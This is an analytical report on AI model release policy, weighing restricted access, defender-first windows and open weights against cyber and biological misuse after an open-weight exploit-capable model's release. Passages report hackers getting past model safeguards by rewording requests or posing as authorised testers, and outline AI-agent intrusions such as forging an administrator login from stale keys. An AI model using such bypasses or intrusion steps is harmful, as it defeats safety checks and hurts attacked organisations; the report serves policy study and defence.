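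The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute while the model is restricted, for example by stealing weights, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a foreign open-weight release. Dispersed defenders, such as small utilities and open-source maintainers, can also look for a substitute but may have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers act only if access is easy, so Commey counts their misuse as a yearly harm that depends on the policy. In his baseline, this harm is 0.62 units with minimal restrictions, 0.24 with safeguards and 0.02 under controlled access.

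A policy's score is the benefit people get from using the model, minus the harm from attacks, minus a one-off penalty for losses that nobody can reverse once the weights are public. Later years count for less, and at the baseline discount rate, ρ = 0.35, harm a year from now counts about 30 per cent less than harm today. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between policies are meaningful.

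### When restriction favours attackers

Under controlled access, both sophisticated attackers and dispersed defenders must wait for a substitute. Attackers find one at a yearly rate of λS and defenders at a yearly rate of λD, so each group's average wait in years is one divided by its rate. In Commey's baseline, λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

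After discounting, a group with rate λ has the capability for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the future. This share is 73 per cent for the attackers and 67 per cent for the defenders. Whenever λS is greater than λD, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders, which Commey calls access inversion.

The harm this causes depends on how far the attackers' capability exceeds the defenders', and it rises faster as the attackers pull ahead. The baseline inputs give these results for controlled access:

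| Who has the capability | Share of the discounted future | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 18% | 0.46 |
| Attackers only | 16% | 1.24 |
| Defenders only | 9% | 0.12 |
| Both groups | 57% | 0.49 |

The periods when only attackers have the capability make up 16 per cent of the discounted future but account for about 35 per cent of the harm in this table. If the two rates were swapped, so that defenders usually found a substitute first, total harm would fall by about 13 per cent.

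Access inversion is a reason to doubt that restriction gives defenders more time, but it doesn't show that the developer should publish, because publishing ends the wait for attackers as well as defenders. For each group, the capability that immediate release adds, measured at a later time t, is q × e^(−λt). Here q is how useful the model is to the group, λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute at time t. After one year in the baseline, release adds 0.43 units to the attackers and 0.47 to the defenders. This slightly favours defenders, but the result can reverse if the model is much more useful for attack. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Release then adds 0.68 units to the attackers and 0.61 to the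 defenders.

Release also enables opportunistic attackers, who would not have looked for a substitute, and the developer can't undo the release. Both drawbacks remain even if restriction would not slow a hostile state down because it already has an equivalent model. In that case, the yearly gains from publishing with safeguards must still exceed the added opportunistic misuse by ρ times the one-off loss. With the baseline numbers, that margin is 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13 units a year.

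Commey simplifies the model by assuming that harm rises in proportion to the attackers' lead, then derives the substitution rate above which release is the better policy. Suppose that publishing would leave society 6 units worse off if sophisticated attackers had no other route to the capability, and that giving it to them today would cause 10 units of harm. Release is then better if they would have had a substitute for more than 60 per cent of the discounted future anyway. At ρ = 0.35, they would have to find one in less than about 23 months on average. If publishing would leave society 12 units worse off instead, release would not be better however quickly attackers found substitutes.

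### The chance that defenders finish in time

The value of a defender-first window depends mainly on whether the selected defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the defenders' yearly deployment rate and τ the length of the window in years. Commey assumes that deployment and substitution happen independently, each at a constant rate.

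The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

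| Deployment rate μ | Substitution rate λS | Window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Two weeks | 9% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Four months | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Seven months | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Four months | 13% |
| 2.5 | 4 | Four months | 34% |
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11% |

For the two-week row with μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95, the calculation is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 14/365)) = 0.725 × 0.124 = 0.09. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks, and in July AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. The rates are illustrative, so the table doesn't give the actual chances of success for Z.ai's partners or anyone else. Defenders take an average of about five months at a deployment rate of 2.5, and two years at a rate of 0.5. By early November, maintainers had fixed only 12 per cent of the open-source flaws reported to them, so the higher rate may be optimistic for volunteers.

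For Project Glasswing, τ would be the time until another company published an equally capable model, and λS would cover only earlier routes such as theft. If no attacker had an earlier route, a four-month window with μ = 2.5 would give defenders a 57 per cent chance instead of 50.

Faster deployment helps more than a longer window in this example. Doubling the four-month window raises the chance of success from 50 to 65 per cent, but doubling the deployment rate raises it to 72 per cent. A longer window also leaves attackers more time to find a substitute. With μ = 0.5 and λS = 4, even an unlimited window would give defenders only a one-in-nine chance of success.

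### When removable safeguards are worth keeping

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The safeguards can still be worth including if they deter enough opportunistic attackers without obstructing too much legitimate work. In the simplified version of the model, the condition is:

(δm − βfd + bG − bO)/ρ + IO − IG > 0

Here m is the yearly opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that safeguards deter. Safeguards reduce the defenders' capability, d, by a share f, and β is the harm that each unit of that capability prevents. The other yearly benefits are bG with safeguards and bO without them. IG and IO are the one-off losses from publishing with and without safeguards.

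In the baseline of the full model, safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, which prevents 0.38 units of harm a year. They also obstruct defenders, which adds 0.08 units of harm, and reduce other benefits by 0.06. The net gain is about 0.25 units a year, as well as a smaller one-off loss. With the other inputs unchanged, safeguards would be worth keeping if they deterred more than about 14 per cent of opportunistic misuse.

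Nobody has measured that share, though a randomised experiment with novice attackers could estimate part of it.

### Which policy wins in the simulation

Commey first calculated each policy's score using the baseline inputs. He then varied thirteen of the inputs and compared the policies again at 2,048 combinations of their values, spread evenly across the ranges he chose.

| Policy | Baseline score | Combinations in which it scored best |
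|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy does best under some conditions. Minimal restrictions do best when there is very little opportunistic misuse to deter, safeguarded open weights when misuse is moderate, and the defender-first window when it is higher. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes.

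The defender-first window has the best baseline score, but that score assumes a window of 1.72 years, much longer than any developer's lead in 2026. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation. With the same formula and inputs, a four-month window scores −1.111, almost exactly the same as publishing with safeguards immediately. The shorter window lowers the harm from attacks and postpones the irreversible losses, but it also postpones the benefits of wider access and adds a separate delay cost. So even when defenders have a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, the window can add almost nothing to the total score.

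The percentages in the last column depend heavily on the ranges that Commey chose, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrower ranges reduce the share won by controlled access to 7.7 per cent, and wider ones raise it to 32.3 per cent. With the wider ranges, safeguarded open weights lead by only about one percentage point. The defender-first window won 642 combinations, but 118 of them by less than 0.01 units.

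How often controlled access won depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse and the size of the benefits from wider access than on how quickly attackers found substitutes. Controlled access won 25.3 per cent of combinations in the quarter of the range where attackers found substitutes most slowly, and 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they found them fastest. For opportunistic misuse, the share rose from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range to 38.2 per cent in the highest. A debate that focuses only on how soon attackers will catch up therefore leaves out some of the quantities that most affect the result.

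### Problems with constant rates

With a constant deployment rate, defenders who haven't yet finished are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later week. Real defenders have to confirm a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. If each step takes a third of the time on average, still about five months in total, the chance of success in a two-week window falls from 9 per cent to 0.3 per cent. In a four-month window it falls from 50 to 37 per cent, and in a seven-month window only from 63 to 61. The formula is therefore most misleading for short windows like Z.ai's.

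The deployment rate can also fall as defenders find more flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations with limited capacity to repair flaws. In this model, too many reports make sorting them less effective and leave a growing backlog, so faster discovery alone isn't enough to make the systems secure. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks and lets the number of attackers targeting a flaw grow until it is patched. As a result, a delay late in the process can do more damage than the same delay at the start.

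Attackers also respond to what defenders do. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), attackers choose how hard to search for a flaw after seeing how much defenders have invested. They stop searching when the defenders' discovery rate multiplied by their repair rate reaches a threshold. This threshold is higher when an attack is worth more or searching costs less. If the product is a quarter of the threshold, the chance of a compromise is 50 per cent. Doubling both rates would quadruple the product, bringing it to the threshold and reducing the chance to zero. But attackers may at first search harder as defenders get better at finding flaws, so a small improvement can reduce the risk by less than it would if the attack rate stayed constant.

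Substitutes don't arrive at a steady rate either. Commey acknowledges that his formula rules out shocks that affect both groups at once, but the publication of GLM-5.3 was such a shock. It gave attackers and the defenders who lacked early access the same model on the same day.

The formula treats access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are often partial. In cybersecurity, for example, measured lags ranged from under three to nearly seven months, depending on the skill. Protection can be partial too. If each of 1,000 flaws has a 50 per cent chance of being fixed in time, defenders can expect to fix 500. That may greatly reduce the number of attacks on some systems, but it does little for a system that attackers can enter through any one of the remaining flaws.

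In Commey's model, the attackers' substitution rate includes theft and purchased access, but it doesn't rise when the developer admits more defenders. In practice, more defenders mean more accounts to steal. For example, if a larger programme raised μ from 2.5 to 3 but also raised λS from 0.95 to 2, the chance of success in four months would fall from 50 to 49 per cent. Commey also leaves out the help that defenders' published fixes can give attackers.

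Commey lists six quantities that haven't been measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute by any route, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release. Better formulas wouldn't supply this missing data. The lag between two models' release dates can't stand in for any of these quantities, because attackers may get a substitute before the second release or need more time after it to use one. To estimate them, developers would have to record which defenders received a model, when they deployed protection, and when attackers could first use a substitute.

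### A release game without rival developers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for early access, but with a different assumption about attackers. In its game, a laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Until then, attackers use the previous generation. Defenders look for flaws, then write and test patches, while attackers look for the same flaws and build exploits. Once a patch is out, attackers can also compare the old and new code.

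No public measurements exist of how quickly a model completes each step in the game, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the weekly success rates from benchmark results. Under these estimates, an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender using it needs about 9 weeks to find the flaw and write and test a patch. Users then take about 9 more weeks to install the patch. An attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks instead of 7.

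Giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much, because defenders have more steps to complete. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' overall outcome barely changes. Similarly, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that making attack, defence and the arrival of new flaws all four times as fast leaves the typical number of open flaws unchanged but raises exploits per unit of time from 2.06 to 8.24.

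Commey's baseline is more favourable to broad access. When everyone has a safeguarded open-weight model, yearly harm from sophisticated attackers is 0.36 units, compared with 0.46 when neither side has the capability. Opportunistic misuse adds 0.24, so total harm still rises. The reduction in harm from sophisticated attackers comes partly from assuming that each defender's work also protects others, as when one maintainer fixes a program that thousands of organisations use. This assumption is one of the main reasons the two models differ, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

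For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best early-access window is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there are two. The 24-week window lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate release. When they varied the estimated success rates within the panel's range of disagreement, early access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on which two generations of model they compared. This general result is firmer than the number of weeks, which depends on how much loss they assume delay causes.

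In their game, attackers can't get the new model until the laboratory releases it, which is like setting λS to zero. But GLM-5.3 came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, before a 168-day window would have ended. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories for future work. In Commey's model, if the head start is the window's only benefit and every delay has some downside, the best window shrinks towards zero as attackers find substitutes faster.

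### What deadlines do to defenders

The older debate about disclosing software flaws suggests another limit. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that decides when to release a patch. In their model, the maker typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body can do better by shortening the secrecy period, which pushes the maker to finish sooner. A longer period also doesn't always produce a better patch.

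In Commey's formula, the deployment rate stays the same whatever the deadline, so a longer window always raises the chance that defenders finish in time. If defenders slow down when they have more time, a longer window could lower that chance. Suppose a developer extends a window from four months to seven, and the deployment rate drops from 2.5 to 1.5 as a result. With λS = 0.95, the chance of success falls from 50 to 47 per cent.

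Arora and colleagues also considered workarounds, which users can apply while they wait for a patch. Workarounds give the public body a stronger reason to shorten the protected period, but they can increase the total cost to society, because users who apply them leave those who can't worse off. Early access could have a similar effect if large partners protected themselves and attackers turned to organisations outside the programme.

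A deadline works best on a company that could fix a flaw sooner but has other priorities. It can't free up time for a volunteer maintainer. An early-access programme can include both, so one end date is unlikely to suit every partner.

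## What happened after GLM-5.3 was released

On 28 August 2026, anyone who could afford the hardware became able to run a model that builds exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Several people had predicted in April what would happen if attackers got such a model. By early December, no attack publicly linked to an open-weight model had done damage on the scale that the most pessimistic of them feared. They may have overstated the danger, but defenders may also have prepared well in the months before August, and some of the damage may not have come to light yet.

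### What people expected in the spring

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collected several of the warnings. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said it expected abilities like Mythos Preview's to spread before long, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". On 9 April, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote that the model would give attackers zero-day exploits "for essentially all the software on Earth" and that "It would be chaos." Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

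Anthropic's warning included no date or measure of severity, so almost any outcome would fit it. Wiblin and Mowshowitz made a more definite prediction, but it was about Mythos itself, in a month when hardly anyone had fixed the flaws Mythos could find. GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months later, so its release tests a milder version of their prediction.

Lambert had argued against the alarm that same week in his newsletter, Interconnects, in a piece titled *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He roughly guessed that a model like Mythos had 8 trillion parameters and would need about 100 data-centre chips, at some $10,000 a day. At that price, he argued, an open-weight equivalent would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He also expected that it would take 6 to 18 months for someone to openly reproduce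 a closed laboratory's capability. He admitted that he didn't know how bad the state of the world's software was, or how much of the most important software people could clean up with months of private access.

Both barriers turned out lower than Lambert expected. The delay was shorter, and GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth of the parameters he guessed. Saxe estimated in June that GLM-5.2, which is the same size, would run on eight chips. That costs roughly $400 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the rate for Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3. So if attackers did less harm than Wiblin feared, the price of running the model probably isn't the main reason.

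Saxe expected an underground market to grow up around hosting open-weight models, and he thought attacks run largely by AI agents were likely in 2026.

Uren argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting Mythos was already futile because ordinary hacking no longer needed the best models. He described a low-skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past every one by rewording the request. Uren thought Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine, would have worked just as well. If he is right, GLM-5.3 helped most attackers less than its ability to build exploits suggests, because they already had models that were good enough.

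### The argument over open weights in July and August

In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which left open what should happen to the ones that do. Astral Codex Ten reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM-5.3's weights were public in August.

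Astral Codex Ten predicted some billions of dollars in damage, a few lawsuits and then a panicked ban on open weights. It dismissed the idea that hacking would bring down the internet, arguing that governments would step in long before that.

The US government was already threatening action for a different reason. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that a White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions would be "on the table". Uren also expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of an intrusion like the one OpenAI's models had carried out at Hugging Face.

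Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI had signed the July letter, but a company can support open weights in general and still worry about one skill. OpenAI also sells the hosted alternative, so it had a commercial reason to worry. Brockman's forecast is much milder than the disaster Wiblin described and close to what Lambert himself came to expect.

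### Attacks by AI agents

As of early December, no investigators appeared to have publicly identified GLM-5.3 as an attacker's model. The best-documented campaign since its release used DeepSeek, a model from another Chinese developer.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks by a hacking group that the security company links to China. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. It used ARTEX, an open-source program that divides a break-in among several AI agents. CrowdStrike had usually seen people at a keyboard issue up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX, the rate could exceed 1,500, according to a CrowdStrike executive cited in Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026).

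The agents worked much faster than people but used familiar methods. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body that did not require the agent to build a new exploit. The operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the body's mail server, containing keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. It then found remote-access settings in a user's sent mail and used them, with another key from the operator, to reach the internal network.

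It is unclear how many of the 200 organisations the group got into. Kapko's figure of about 140 includes both confirmed break-ins and others in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. Zorz reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group acted inside the networks of nine organisations after breaking in. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

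Where the model was running matters more to the dispute over open weights. Neither Kapko nor Zorz reports whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for a hosted service. If it used a hosted service, it might have done the same even if DeepSeek had never published any weights. The group also used a second, commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a day of the month still to go. This fits Saxe's prediction that such attacks would come in 2026. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, because both months came after its release and there is no earlier baseline. ARTEX, a free attack program that can raise the number of attacks whichever model it runs on, was also spreading at the time. CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*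 (2026) that an unidentified attacker used it to steal data from financial institutions, and Microsoft reported its use by another China-linked group, Storm-0940.

Attackers were also running agents successfully before GLM-5.3 existed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED article about four groups active between May and August. One compromised at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. The groups mostly used versions of Claude and often got past its safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers.

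In other cases, people and agents shared the work. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu, describes one such ransomware attack. Zorz reports another, on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for a day and waited two weeks before installing an agent. Within three to four days, they controlled the accounts that administer the whole network.

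### Black October

In the third week of October, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that people began calling it Black October. The most alarming news was about PHP, the programming language that much of the web runs on. Two security teams, Calif and Wiz, had each found a pair of flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server.

Silcock (2026) reports in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that both teams used hosted models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Silcock, a software developer who stresses that he is not a security expert, notes that a human audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP Foundation left it unfixed because it had bigger concerns, it couldn't agree on a repair, and nobody could work out how to exploit the flaw. So for that flaw, the models mainly showed that an exploit was possible.

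*The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that defenders had more than two months to prepare before the flaws became public. The details then leaked, and the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. PHP's developers brought the patch forward by a day, to 21 October, but Silcock reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when it came out. Operators took government websites and the Internet Archive offline until they could repair them.

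Two days after the patch, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* that exploitation was under way. CrowdStrike expected practical obstacles to limit its spread at first. Hashim and colleagues considered the episode a narrow win for defenders, but warned that many sites would take weeks or months to install the fix and some never would.

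The same week, GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected versions going back 12 years. Someone soon tried to use it against Alpine Linux, a free operating system whose developers run their own GitLab server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the developers rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab hadn't been enough, because the flaw remained in Ruby, the programming language that GitLab runs on. Defenders can therefore remain exposed even after promptly installing an update.

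Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had risen from about 4,000 in April to 15,000. It is an AI-written summary of a newsletter, so it is less reliable than the other sources. The figure doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers used. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI executive, had compared the week to the start of March 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns. But by his count, as Le Fil IA relays it, only 4 of about 16 major incidents had happened that week. In the others, people were announcing what they had found earlier.

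Much of Black October therefore consisted of defenders publishing flaws they had found themselves, some with hosted models, so it is poor evidence that open-weight models were causing harm. It did give attackers more published flaws to work with. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers started using a different GitLab flaw in September, one day after its disclosure. There is no publicly established account of which models they used, if any.

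### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new thing about the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows the risk of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, but it is not evidence that the thieves needed GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model.

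The theft also shows why total losses are a bad measure of the release's effect. Astral Codex Ten had predicted that criminals using open-weight models would cause billions of dollars in damage, and this theft alone exceeded $6 billion, apparently without the use of such models. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for many years, so their losses are a poor way to detect a new kind of harm.

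### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before Black October, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had got out as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would clearly have been more incidents, but expected more "an acceleration than a step change in risk". He wrote that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

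Some critics replied that nobody had predicted a true disaster. Wiblin's words are enough to answer that, although Anthropic's announcement was more guarded.

A bigger problem with Lambert's argument is that defenders were better prepared in August than in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Mozilla had fixed the Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found, and software makers had disclosed serious flaws in record numbers. Defenders also had newer hosted models that were better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. If Mythos had been openly released in April, attackers would have had the strongest exploit builder available to use against software that nobody had yet fixed with it.

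The repair figures partly support Lambert. By late August, maintainers had fixed less than 2 per cent of the possible flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans. If attackers with GLM-5.3 left most of the rest alone, something other than patching stopped them. This argument is weaker for browsers and operating systems, which would be natural targets for a mass attack, because their makers patched many flaws themselves.

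Hashim and colleagues quote Saxe as writing that cheaper offensive capability "doesn't immediately translate into damages". In his view, criminals find it much harder to carry out a whole operation with limited computing power and without getting caught than to break into a network, which was never their main bottleneck. Lambert makes a similar point about Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, in which the attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious page. These obstacles probably protect some victims better than others. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email has nearly finished once inside, whereas a ransomware gang still has to disable a company's systems and collect a payment.

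On 30 October, after Black October and the first news of the Binance theft, Lambert revised part of his argument. He still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it". He wrote that he should have defined "fine", and that the word understates what is coming for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence. He now expected that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe.

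In the revision, Lambert concedes that the costs will be higher than "fine" implied, but not that an open Mythos in April would have been a disaster. The revision also makes his claim harder to test, because if "fine" can include an expensive upheaval across the industry, few outcomes short of collapse would prove him wrong. Anthropic's "could be severe" has much the same weakness.

### Overstated danger or a useful head start?

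Anthropic interprets the same events the opposite way. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start "before malicious actors had access to similarly capable models", and that such models had now arrived. A quiet autumn could mean that the head start worked or that the danger had been small all along.

The lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that there have been none. CrowdStrike could name the models behind several campaigns because the attackers had left their own servers exposed. A more careful group running GLM-5.3 privately would leave no exposed server, and the model's developer would have no log of the attack. If investigators identify the model in one AI-run attack out of 20, then even after 20 attacks with GLM-5.3 there would be a 36 per cent chance that they hadn't identified it in any of them. Attacks also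 take time to discover. Anthropic's September report described misuse going back to the previous December, and a spy who gets in quietly may stay hidden for longer.

Some observations would fit one explanation better than the other:

| Where to look | If people overstated the danger | If the head start worked |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attacks by GLM-5.3 on April and August versions of the same programs | It struggles with both | It breaks many more of the April versions |
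| Machines that never installed the fixes from spring and summer | Few break-ins, as on updated machines | Many more break-ins than on updated machines |
| Software that early-access partners scanned, and similar software they didn't | Little AI-assisted harm to either | Most of the harm falls on the unscanned software |
| Attackers' own records, when investigators obtain them | They rarely need new exploits | They try to build exploits and fail because of recent fixes |

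The laboratory test would be the easiest to run. Suppose GLM-5.3 broke the April versions of 30 out of 50 programs, but the August versions of only 12. The changes made between those months would have blocked 60 per cent of the attacks that had worked, although some of those fixes would have happened without early access. If it broke 30 programs in both versions, early access would have achieved little, and the calm after the release would need another explanation, such as Saxe's point about the rest of a criminal operation.

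The test could overstate how easy the April versions were to attack, because GLM-5.3 may have learned about some of the fixes during training. At launch, Z.ai had not disclosed the model's knowledge cutoff, so researchers would have to estimate it or use flaws that became public after the model's release.

Comparing scanned with unscanned software has a different weakness, because the first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which probably already had better security. Attackers' records avoid both problems, and CrowdStrike has already recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's agents, which tried another route whenever one failed. If CrowdStrike counted how many of those failures involved flaws fixed since April, it would directly measure how much the repairs hindered one real attacker.

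## Biological misuse, where defences take longer to build

A head start of a few months would achieve much less against biological misuse than it did against Firefox bugs. Mozilla could fix a bug once and send the fix to every user, so a few months with Mythos Preview were enough to remove hundreds of bugs. There is no equivalent way to make people immune to a virus, and most other defences take months or years to build.

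### What a few months can achieve

Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually quickly, but British regulators still authorised the first one almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That delay is longer than any of the capability lags measured in cybersecurity, and making and delivering enough doses for most of the world took much longer.

The vaccine developers also knew which virus they were fighting, whereas defenders with early access to an AI model don't know which pathogen a future attacker might choose, if any. Mozilla's engineers had an easier task, because they could search Firefox for the same bugs that an attacker with a similar model would probably find.

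Some biological defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting unusual outbreaks, work against many pathogens. But governments have to pay for them, and hospitals and laboratories have to run them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

Commey's formula illustrates the difference. If attackers have no other route to a model during a four-month window, defenders who need five months on average have a 55 per cent chance of finishing in time, while those who need three years on average have an 11 per cent chance. Even 11 per cent is generous, because the formula is for work done in a single step. If the three years are divided into three stages of equal average length, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

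AI can speed up some of this work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes its use in early-warning systems and in designing vaccines and treatments. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds diagnostics and tools for tracing where a pathogen came from. However, a vaccine designed in a week still has to go through trials and be manufactured.

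A short head start is probably most useful for screening DNA orders. Researchers buy custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which check the customer and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. Software does much of this checking, so an improvement can spread almost as fast as a security patch. According to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed some toxin variants designed with AI, and the software's suppliers then deployed patches. Screening companies with early access to a new model could look for similar gaps before anyone else had it.

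A patch helps only where companies screen their orders, and the Belfer Center points out that no binding US rule requires all private suppliers to do so. Passing such a law could easily take longer than four months. But once in place, screening still works after a model's weights are public, unlike the model's refusals. It applies to every customer, whether they planned the order with a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

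### The 2025 forecasts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities. The organisation behind the study summarised it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which gives these medians for the experts:

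| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed models, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this would put the experts' estimate at 1.5 per cent. But it is a written test, and some experts may have assumed that a model able to pass it would also be a great help in a laboratory.

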